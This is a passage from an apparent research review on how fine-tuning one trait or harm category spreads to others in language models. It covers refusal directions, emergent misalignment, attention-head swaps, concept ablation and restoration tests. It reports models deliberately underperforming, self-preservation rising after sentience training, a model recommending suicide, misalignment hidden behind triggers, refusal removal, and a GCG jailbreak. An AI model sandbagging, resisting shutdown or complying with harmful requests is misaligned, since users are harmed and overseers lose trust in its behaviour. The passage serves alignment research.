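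The researchers then tried to prevent the side effects by training character directly. They wrote a constitution describing a model that complies with harmful requests, endorses doing so, and still refuses when instructed to. They added questions about this constitution to the training data, and in one version they also added synthetic documents based on it. The resulting models still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed regret about their answers less often, and were more likely to refuse when instructed to in the system prompt. They continued to support delusions, and the version trained on synthetic documents deliberately underperformed more often.

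A model can therefore comply with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned. As with a retain set, though, the extra training may have created this separation, so the result doesn't show that compliance and good character were separate before that training. The researchers also checked whether the misalignment was still there but appeared only after a trigger. Putting harmful requests earlier in the conversation slightly increased misalignment in the version trained on documents, but it stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

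### Twenty-four traits in one matrix

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) looked beyond compliance and measured how training on each of 24 traits affected the others. The traits included narcissism, cooperation, care for the user and claiming to be sentient. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B on 50 example answers per trait. They then tested every trait on at least 100 questions and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100.

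To compare traits with different starting levels, they converted the scores to log-odds and averaged these over the test questions. If $\ell_B$ is this average for trait $B$ and $\sigma_B$ is the spread of the individual values, the transfer from $A$ to $B$ is

$$S(A\to B)=\frac{\ell_B^{\text{after training }A}-\ell_B^{\text{before}}}{\sigma_B}.$$

Held-out traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the trained one. Some of the transfer was unwelcome. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

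Much of the transfer had little to do with the trained trait. To predict how training on one trait would change a second, Hunter and colleagues averaged the changes in the second after training on all the other traits. This prediction uses no information about the trained trait, yet its rank correlation with the actual transfer was 0.58. They call the shared change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, it included more claims of sentience, fewer refusals of harmful requests and less concern for the user.

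This drift pointed back toward the base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions, and at 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Training on neutral examples, chosen to show no particular trait, moved traits about half as far as typical transfer did. A researcher who skipped these comparisons could mistake a partial loss of chat training for a link between, say, sentience claims and care for the user.

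The remaining transfer is neither uniform nor fully separate. Hunter and colleagues looked for groups of traits that changed together and found three, which account for about half of the variation:

- narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking, flattery and claims of superintelligence
- agreeableness and care for users and animals, with punitiveness and spite at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

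The groups were nearly the same in all three models, but this analysis pooled fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and two kinds of prompting. The fine-tuning runs that raised a trait support only one or two groups by themselves. The models also learned from the same example answers, which may explain some of the agreement.

The matrix was far from symmetric. After fine-tuning, the effect of $A$ on $B$ had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of $B$ on $A$, compared with 0.56 after reinforcement learning. Unequal sensitivity to a shared weight can't easily explain a correlation this low, because the two effects would differ in size but should still have the same sign. A simpler explanation is that 50 examples of a trait also carry a style and traces of other traits. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate these properties of the data from properties of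 the model.

Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for users or care for animals in either chat model, perhaps because the models already scored high. Hunter and colleagues left these runs out of the matrix, so it shows less about what happens when training strengthens a good trait than when it strengthens a bad one.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory makes a more specific prediction than "related traits move together". It arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbours have compatible goals and opposites are in tension. Choi, Lee and colleagues list them in four groups in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025). Achievement and power lie opposite benevolence and universalism, while self-direction, stimulation and hedonism lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

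If value $i$ sits at angle $\phi_i$ on the circle, the simplest prediction for transfer is

$$T_{i\to j}\propto\cos(\phi_i-\phi_j).$$

Training a model to value benevolence should raise universalism, lower power and achievement, and have little effect on values a quarter of the way round the circle of values. A general loss of chat training or a broad override would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so finding it would be much more informative than finding uniform transfer.

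No study seems to have convincingly tested whether training a model on one value changes the others. Nie and colleagues trained the nine other values to stay where they were, so their matrix can't show how training one value alone would have affected them. Choi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 154 value profiles, each of which set all ten values at once, so they didn't train any value alone.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, come closest. They measured all ten values before and after targeting one of them, using judgements about actions in everyday scenarios. Most of their experiments used prompts, but they also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-4B. For a target value $v$ and another value $w$, they define

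$$\tilde\delta_v(w)=\frac{\text{average change in }w}{|\text{average change in }v|}.$$

This number keeps its sign, so one could compare it directly with the circle. For instance, lowering power should make it negative for achievement and positive for universalism. But Chen and Shen targeted only four values (security, power, stimulation and hedonism), so they can fill at most four of the ten rows.

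They report that values moved together in ways consistent with human value structure. Their main index is poor evidence for this, because it squares the correlations between values and so treats neighbouring values that rise together the same as opposing values that move apart. The correlations were also weak in the prompting experiments, where the index was between 0.09 and 0.15. An index that low is possible only if it leaves out each value's correlation with itself. With ten values, the typical correlation between two of them is then a third of the index, or 0.03 to 0.05.

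*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used a different list of 15 values, chosen because they show in a chatbot's answers. Models trained on justice often expressed fairness, and models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, but these pairs are close to synonyms. The paper's lists of values expressed after training also give the most frequent ones, which are not necessarily the ones that increased. Empathy and understanding appear in most of these lists.

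Fine-tuning alone raised the share of the chat models' answers that expressed the target value only from about 3% to about 4%, so Arora and colleagues combined it with a system prompt for most of their results. With both, targeting empathy or honesty increased refusals of harmful requests, while targeting violence or deception reduced them. Targeting creativity reduced them most, which does not fit a simple scale from good to bad values.

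*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found some evidence of the circle inside models. It computed one direction for each of the ten values, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation between them, in an arrangement resembling Schwartz's. But a model trained on human writing could represent how human values relate without its own values being linked in the same way. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on each trait shifted a model's activations. After they removed the shift common to all the fine-tunes, the shifts for traits with opposite behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

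### Shared values or an inferred writer

Training on one value may change others because the model infers what kind of person or text the examples come from and fills in the other traits to match. Transfer would then follow correlations between traits in human writing, so transfer alone does not show that the model stores the values together.

System prompts provide some of the best evidence for this. When Hunter and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a model to show a trait, the effects on other traits correlated at 0.58 with the effects of fine-tuning. A prompt doesn't change weights, so it can't have damaged or strengthened a stored value. But part of the agreement could come from the tests, since the same questions and judge produced both sets of scores.

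They also tested whether correlations between human traits predict the transfer. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the transfer matrix from personality research, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the fine-tuning results. The correlation was about the same (around 0.35) when Claude had no theory to follow, so the human data did not improve on its general guesses. The table shows some of the successes and failures.

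| Trained trait | Held-out trait | Prediction from human data | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty and humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | Rise | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | Fall | +0.84 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |

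These failures are weaker evidence against the idea of an inferred writer than they might seem, because a model learns from text, which may not match the people that personality questionnaires describe. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, models trained to value power produced more hate speech but less deception and physical violence. The researchers checked the training arguments labelled with power and found that many called for preventing violence. The transfer had followed what those texts argued, regardless of what powerful people are like.

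The model that writes the training examples can also affect the results. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models wrote without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits shifted toward those of the writing model when it was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the correlation for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance. Training on one trait can therefore pass on the writing model's other traits, even if they are unrelated to that trait in the trained model.

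The helpful-only experiments suggest something similar. Training on answers to the same harmful requests caused different amounts of misalignment depending on which model had written the answers. A commenter who had run a similar experiment reported that answers that gave plain instructions caused much less misalignment than answers that sounded obedient or enthusiastic. Some base models often refused harmful requests after training only on harmless maths conversations. Presumably they treated the text as coming from an AI assistant and had already learned that such assistants refuse.

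Odd results from harmless data could also arise because the model infers what kind of person wrote the data. *Selective Generalization* describes a model that came to prefer media promoting conspiracy theories after fine-tuning on seemingly benign but risky economic decisions. The same kind of person could both take economic risks and prefer such media.

Other results fit the persona account less well. For the same trait and model, transfer from fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42 with transfer from reinforcement learning. Hunter and colleagues take this as evidence that the account is incomplete, since the target trait was the same. But reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so the two methods may have given the model different evidence about the writer. A finding by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI is harder to explain. A helpful-only GPT-4o recommended suicide to users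 who had not raised the subject, and it did so more often after fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people.

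## Checking transfer against weights and activations

A transfer matrix records only behaviour, and models with quite different internals can produce the same matrix. To narrow down the possibilities, researchers look at what fine-tuning changed inside the model. The weakest check is to measure the similarity between the changes that two fine-tunes made to the weights or activations. A better one is to identify the components that contribute most to the behaviour in each fine-tuned model and see how much the two sets overlap. The strongest is to remove those components and see whether the behaviour disappears, or swap them between models and see whether the behaviour moves with them.

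### Why similar changes prove little

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two fine-tunes by the cosine between the changes they make to weights or activations. But the cosine can be zero for two fine-tunes that do the same thing, and close to 1 for two with opposite effects on the behaviour.

Suppose a model computes its refusal score as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal on every prompt. Training on fraud lowers $w_1$ by 1, and training on malware lowers $w_2$ by 1. The weight changes, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, have a cosine of 0, but the two fine-tuned models respond identically to every prompt. Now suppose the first weight controls only the format of answers and the second controls only refusal. If two fine-tunes change these weights by $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, the cosine is 0.98, but one fine-tune makes refusal more likely and the other makes it less likely.

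*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) isn't a safety study, but it reports how similar separately trained LoRAs are. LoRAs trained for the same task from the same starting model, but with different random seeds, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.424. For different starting models, the average was 0.0013, still about six times the value for random vectors. So a researcher who finds a cosine similarity of 0.4 between a fraud fine-tune and a malware fine-tune can't call it low without first training the fraud fine-tune twice with different seeds and comparing the two.

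LoRA adds complications of its own. For any invertible matrix $R$, its weight change $BA$ satisfies

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A).$$

Many different pairs of matrices therefore give exactly the same change. For this reason, *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns against comparing the $A$ or $B$ matrices directly, and compares the subspaces they span instead. But subspace overlap and the cosine measure different things, as *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out. If one LoRA adds $\Delta W$ and another adds $-\Delta W$, they use the same directions, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine is −1.

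*Mostly Reading* also describes a baseline that comes from LoRA's structure. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If $A$ stays close to those values, two LoRAs that receive the same gradient $G$ have weight changes roughly proportional to $GA_1^\top A_1$ and $GA_2^\top A_2$. Each random $A$ passes on only the part of the gradient that lies in $r$ of the $d$ input dimensions, so the expected cosine between them is about $r/d$. For rank 64 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.016, so two fine-tunes could look almost unrelated even if their training signals were identical.

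Activations have the opposite problem, because they look similar before and after training whatever the training changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In layer 22, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.980. When Chopra rewrote the same activations as combinations of sparse autoencoder features, the similarity was 0.707. A cosine similarity of 0.98 still allows a perpendicular change a fifth as long as the original vector, which could easily be enough to switch a behaviour on or off.

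Kodama and colleagues studied two-layer networks in which they knew which weights encoded each clause, so they could check whether retraining had reversed the erasure. Nobody has such a map for a language model, so similarity scores need baselines, and most of the evidence has to come from interventions.

### Many refusal directions with one effect

The single-direction account of refusal had the advantage of being based on interventions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the result held across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. However, after the researchers removed the direction from Llama 2 7B, 79.9% of harmful requests succeeded without the model's default system prompt, but only 22.6% succeeded with it. The system prompt could apparently still prevent harmful answers by some route other than this direction. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt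 made little difference.

The eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Sampling noise can't explain cosines this low, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal had average cosines of at least 0.95. The eleven directions fell into two broad groups, one for unsafe content and one for requests that the model couldn't fulfil or understand.

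A cosine of 0.5 might suggest that the directions are about half shared, but it could arise with nothing shared at all. Ten of the eleven directions use harmless prompts from the same pool. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two kinds of refused request, and $h$ the average for the harmless pool. Suppose that all three are perpendicular and equally long. Then

$$\cos(a-h,\;b-h)=\frac{h\cdot h}{2\,(h\cdot h)}=0.5 .$$

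The similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same $h$ twice. Park and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same topic and form.

The token at which researchers read the activations matters too. Reblitz-Richardson found that at the token where the model is about to answer, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can reach cosines of 0.41 to 0.51 by chance. If the activations varied equally in all dimensions, that figure would be about 0.012. Joad and colleagues read Gemma 2 at this kind of token. Reblitz-Richardson did not test Gemma 2, so Gemma 2's chance level could differ, but Joad and colleagues' cosines alone are weak evidence of a shared core.

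The steering results are better evidence, since adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals in much the same way. A simple model shows how distinct directions can do this. Let each direction be

$$\hat r_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i ,$$

where $c$ is common to all kinds of refusal, $u_i$ belongs to kind $i$, and these vectors are perpendicular and of length one. The cosine between any two directions is then $\rho$. Suppose that the decision to refuse depends only on $c$, and that the $u_i$ affect the wording. With $\rho=0.5$, adding $\alpha\hat r_i$ moves the activation by $0.71\alpha$ along $c$, whichever kind the researcher chooses. The refusal rate is the same each time and the style differs.

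Removing a direction works differently, because ablating $\hat r_i$ from an activation along $\hat r_j$ leaves some of the component along $c$. The remaining component is $\sqrt{\rho}\,(1-\rho)$, which for $\rho=0.5$ is half the original. If half is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses. Ablating the average of all the directions removes the whole component along $c$. This would explain why removing any one direction from Gemma 2 did so little and removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds did so much.

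The other two models fit the pattern less well. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction computed from prompts that test for excessive refusal undid 73.5% of refusals by itself, close to the 87.1% for the mixed direction, while most of the other single directions undid less than 10%. In Llama 3, single directions undid between 14.1% and 39.1% of refusals, and the mixed direction undid 69.5%. Some directions are probably much closer to the common part than others.

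Joad and colleagues looked for the common part with sparse autoencoders. A small set of features appeared among the strongest refusal features for all eleven kinds, and many others appeared for only one or a few. Steering along the average of a kind's ten strongest features again raised refusals, while steering along random features had a much weaker effect. They also rebuilt most of each direction from its refusal features, with cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. These reconstructions provide little evidence about sharing, though, because each used features chosen for that kind.

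The effect on style was clearest in Gemma 2. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human made all its refusals cite its own limitations, such as having no body. With the direction for unqualified professional advice, all its refusals cited harm or ethics. The styles were less distinct in Llama 3, where the most common response to steering with the first direction was a refusal citing harm or ethics (48%).

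Even a cosine of zero between two directions doesn't establish that they are independent. Park and colleagues constructed their category-specific remainders to be perpendicular to the general harm direction in each layer. When they added one of these remainders to a harmless prompt's activations in a single layer, the activations in later layers usually pointed more strongly along the general harm direction, and the increase was larger than with random perpendicular directions. Signals that are separate in one layer can therefore contribute to a common signal in later layers. A researcher who compared directions only in the early layer would count several mechanisms, even though intervening on the later signal might reveal only one.

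### How the training method shapes refusal

The answer for one model may not hold for another that behaves similarly. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three pretrained models to refuse. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one.

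In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the attention heads and MLP blocks that caused the refusals. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP blocks process each token separately. The researchers copied a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measured how the output changed.

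In Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning, the component with the strongest effect was an attention head that suppressed refusal. Its normalised effect was −0.33, which weakened to −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, an MLP block that promoted refusal had the largest effect, at 0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-9B, all the components tested had fairly similar effects after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47. Steering a single head in the ordinary Gemma fine-tune barely reduced harmful answers, possibly because other heads compensated.

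These comparisons are imperfect because ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, and because the finished models did not refuse equally well. On one set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against Gemma 31.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.9% after training with reasoning, and never after ORPO. Some of the internal differences may therefore reflect how strongly a model refuses.

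The rankings of components can also be unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking for Gemma had a stability score (a rank correlation) of 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. When stability is this low, a difference between the top-five lists of a fraud fine-tune and a malware fine-tune could be noise. Researchers should first check how much each list changes with new prompts.

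The layers that appear most important can also depend on the measure used. After Gemma was trained with reasoning, the refusal direction was largest in layers 22 to 26, but patching had its largest effects from layer 27 onward. Steering toward refusal in layers 22 to 26 reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the later layers.

In the published checkpoints of the OLMo models, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and the later stages largely preserved it. Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor in the pretrained OLMo-3, with a cosine of 0.155 to the final direction, compared with a matched chance level of 0.070. The supervised fine-tuning examples may therefore strongly influence how many refusal mechanisms a chat model ends up with.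 However, the checkpoints differ in both training data and method, so comparing them doesn't establish which stage caused which effect.

### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued that fine-tunes on different bad data change the same thing when they produce emergent misalignment. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models that had become misaligned through different training sets, and found that the directions were very similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosine similarities between them were above 0.8, but disputes how general the result is.

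Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets in different formats. In some cases they kept the content and changed only the form, for instance by turning a question about blood donation and its bad answer into a piece of code. These are average cosines across layers:

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
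| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when both training sets look like ordinary conversation and mostly disagree when one of them is code. The direction from medical advice is closer to the one from odd tastes in music than to the one from medical advice in another format. Part of the agreement that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore come from the shared format of their data. Changing the format also reduced misalignment itself, by an average of 52.5%.

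Removing directions from the activations gave a similar result. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both fine-tunes had worked through the same direction, removing either model's version should have reduced misalignment. The increase is harder to interpret than the lack of a decrease. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, and zero has no special meaning in a model's activations. If the component is normally far from zero, removing it in effect steers the model, possibly toward misalignment.

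Nadaf provides one of the better baselines for the positive result. After Nadaf removed what was common to any fine-tune, the activation shifts from published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B on medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90. Random LoRAs of matched size scored 0.11 on the same measure, which is higher than the 0.014 that a simple chance calculation gives. All three data sets consist of advice, so the result is compatible with both Soligo and Li.

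Controls matter at least as much when researchers move a direction from one model to another. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covered four model families. Within a model, misalignment directions changed behaviour in 21 to 51 of 115 cases, while random directions of the same size changed at most 2, though the result for Gemma was borderline. Directions translated from one family to another also reduced misalignment, by 13 to 46 points, but random directions reduced it by about as much. Without that control, the reduction would have looked like evidence that the families share a mechanism.

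### Swapping attention heads between fine-tunes

Two models can represent misalignment along the same direction but compute it with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these parts in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

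For each of three fine-tunes, the researchers computed a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations in layer 23 toward the misalignment direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and listed the five with the largest effect for each fine-tune. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, appeared on all three lists.

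Three random lists would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. That baseline is too easy to beat, because some heads may rank highly after any fine-tuning. A ranking for a harmless fine-tune would be a better comparison. All three lists were also computed from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which could have made the lists more alike.

Haseeb and Tahir therefore tested whether the heads affected behaviour. While a fine-tuned model was writing an answer, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

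| Fine-tune | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers. In each fine-tune, intervening on the chosen heads reduced misaligned answers more than intervening on any of those sets, and the answers did not become less coherent. This is good evidence that the chosen heads help cause misalignment. They don't account for all of it, since the medical model kept 59% of its misaligned answers and the other two kept about a quarter.

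The replacement used each model's own five heads, so it doesn't establish that the three common heads do the same job everywhere. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured $S$, the target model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one, and computed

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}.$$

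The ratio is 1 if the donor's heads have the same effect as the target's own, and 0 if they have no more effect than the original model's heads. In the finance model, for example, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's, so the medical model's heads restored a little under 60% of the effect. Across the six pairs of donor and target, the average ratio ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable.

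Both tests used only nine prompts. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval on the reduction in misaligned answers runs from 5.6 to 27.1 percentage points. The swap ratios ranged from 0.02 to 2.73 across prompts. They were measured on fixed answers, so they don't show that one model's heads would make another model write misaligned answers itself. The effect being swapped was also modest, since the three heads changed the preference by 0.06 to 0.12, while fine-tuning as a whole changed it by about 0.29 on ten other prompts.

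All three fine-tunes started from the same model, so each head had the same function before training. Fine-tuning may have strengthened heads that were already well placed to influence the tone or content of advice. The runs also used the same random seed, so the LoRAs may have started from the same random matrices. Haseeb and Tahir did not train a model on insecure code, the case in which Li and colleagues found a different direction. Their result supports a common route for three kinds of bad advice in one model, which is a narrower claim than a common route for emergent misalignment in general.

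A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so replacing that output blocks any effects the head was passing on from changes that fine-tuning made in those layers. Several separate changes could therefore all act through the same heads.

### Removing a concept during training

Swapping parts of a finished model shows which parts it uses to produce misaligned answers, but not whether the effects of training needed those parts to spread beyond the training domain. Concept ablation fine-tuning tests this more directly by blocking a direction during training and measuring whether transfer shrinks.

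*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* applies the method to insecure code. The researchers first fine-tuned a model and looked for directions along which its activations had changed. They read the texts that activated each direction most strongly and selected the directions whose texts related to misalignment, such as crime, violence or secrets. They then fine-tuned the original model again on the same data while projecting these directions out of its activations, which stopped the training from using them. Afterwards they tested the model with the directions left in place.

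The models fine-tuned with concept ablation still learned to write insecure code. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their misaligned answers to general questions fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. Weaker learning could have caused this, so the researchers also trained models on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same level of insecure code, the concept-ablation models were much less misaligned. Ablating directions chosen for their meaning also worked better than ablating random directions or those that had changed most.

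This is probably the most direct evidence so far that a particular internal part carries transfer, because transfer shrank when the directions were removed while the training data, the trained skill and the test questions stayed the same. However, the model may learn to bypass the projection or learn a different unwanted generalisation. The method also depends on finding the right directions. It failed in one multiple-choice task because the researchers could not separate two related grammatical concepts.

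How the ablation works is also uncertain. A commenter suggested that setting a component to zero might steer the model toward misalignment during training. There would then be less pressure to learn misalignment from the data, and the model would seem better behaved once the steering stopped. The researchers tested this by separating the ablation's effect on activations from its effect on gradients. In one of their two models, changing the activations without blocking the gradients worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did nothing, and blocking only the gradients gave most of the benefit. The commenter's explanation may therefore be right for the first model, while in the second, broad misalignment seems to have depended on learning through the blocked directions.

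Nadaf ran a related experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then derived directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

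The narrow behaviour also disappeared. The share of answers that followed the trained bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero, so the ablation may have prevented the model from learning bad advice of any kind. It is hard to tell whether it did, because Nadaf scored both the broad and the narrow behaviour by how aligned the answers were. The insecure-code experiment is more informative because a separate score showed that the model had learned its task.

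Timing made a large difference in Nadaf's experiment. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Broad misalignment may need these directions to form but can then persist through other mechanisms, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention. Projecting the directions out of the weight updates, but not the activations, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). A researcher who tried only this last method would have concluded that the directions were irrelevant.

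Even a clean result from concept ablation would not show what maintained the good behaviour before fine-tuning. In the additive model, where refusal of item $i$ is $a+b_i$, holding $a$ fixed during training forces the $b_i$ of each trained item to fall by the full 4. Held-out items stay at 4 whether refusal was originally stored in $a$ or in the separate $b_i$. The experiment therefore shows that $a$ carries the transfer. Testing whether the original behaviour depended on $a$ requires removing it before any fine-tuning, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

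The two tests are hard to combine for refusal. Suppose a researcher ablated the refusal direction during fine-tuning to check whether the transfer between harm categories that Mushtaq and colleagues observed depends on it. The model would already comply with most harmful requests, so fine-tuning it to comply with fraud requests would change little. Once the researcher restored the direction, the model might again refuse requests in every category, including fraud. The lack of transfer would then be uninformative, because the model would not have learned the trained item either. For the test to be informative, the ablation would have to leave the model able to lose its fraud refusals, just as the insecure-code models could still learn to write insecure code.

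## Predictions and controls that separate the explanations

Most experiments on transfer fit several explanations at once, so telling the explanations apart takes a combination of experiments. Suppose a model refuses two categories of harmful request, A and B. Its refusals could have any of these structures:

- One inhibitor suppresses the harmful answers in both categories.
- Each category has a separate mechanism, and fine-tuning on one category leaves the other's mechanism alone.
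- The inhibitors are layered, so that one acts on A alone and a broader one acts on both A and B.
- Each category has a separate mechanism, but fine-tuning on either category adds an override that outweighs both.

### What each structure predicts

The table gives the predicted refusals under the idealised assumption that training a model to comply in one category removes every inhibitor that acts on that category and no others. In the override row, the original mechanisms instead stay intact. In the last column, the researcher trains the model on A and then restores the original state of the part thought to have produced the refusals of B. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other structure shares.

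| Structure | B, after training on A | A, after training on B | Both, after unrelated training | B, after training on A with a retain set for B | B, after training on A and restoring the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared inhibitor | Fall* | Fall* | Stay* | Stay* | Return* |
| Separate mechanisms | Stay | Stay* | Stay* | Stay* | Never fell |
| Layered inhibitors | Fall* | Stay* | Stay* | Stay* | Return* |
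| Separate mechanisms and an override | Fall* | Fall* | May fall | Stay* | Stay low |

For unlearned facts the predictions are the same, with facts returning where refusals would fall.

Fine-tuning on each item in turn and testing the other shows whether transfer is absent, one-way or two-way. Two-way transfer could mean that the training weakened a shared inhibitor or that it taught the model an override, such as a general tendency to comply. Fine-tuning on unrelated data helps a little to distinguish these explanations, because a model could learn to comply from any data in which it does what the user asks. But a fragile shared inhibitor would also fail under unrelated training.

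Using a retain set doesn't distinguish any of the structures, because the retain set can itself create the separation, as it may have done for Mushtaq and colleagues. The amount of retain data or training needed to protect B might be more informative. If A and B share an inhibitor, the model has to build something new for B, so protecting B should take more data or training than if the mechanisms were already separate. A retain set can also hide a change so that it appears only when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment under a coding prompt when only 5% of the training mix was insecure code.

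### Restoring the suspected part

Restoration is the only column that clearly separates a shared inhibitor from an override, but it is hard to do well. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried something close to it on a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. They computed one refusal direction from the original model and another from the fine-tuned one. They then changed the output matrices $W$ of one layer to

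$$W' = W+\alpha\, r r^\top W,$$

which strengthens whatever the layer already writes along the direction $r$. They tested the model with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 31% of the time before the change, 25% with the fine-tuned model's own direction, and 4% with the original model's direction in the same layer.

The formula only amplifies an existing signal, so some signal along the original direction must have survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore plausibly weakened the original mechanism without destroying it. But the fine-tuned model still refused all 100 ordinary harmful requests before the change, so the experiment improved its resistance to attack more than it restored lost refusals. The result could also be explained by an override, because strengthening refusal could outweigh it. The formula also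 doesn't rescale the directions to length one, so the original direction may have worked better partly because it was longer.

A restoration test should therefore return a part to its original level and go no further. Haseeb and Tahir did this by replacing attention-head outputs in misaligned models with those of the original model. They also applied the replacement used on the misaligned medical model to a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, and the average preference for misaligned answers barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. So the replacement doesn't push every fine-tuned model toward aligned answers.

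Even this kind of restoration can mislead, because copying a head's original output into the fine-tuned model also deletes whatever fine-tuning added to that head. If an override works through the same heads, the refusals of B will return even though the original mechanism never failed. To check for this, the researcher can disable those heads in the original model and see whether it stops refusing B.

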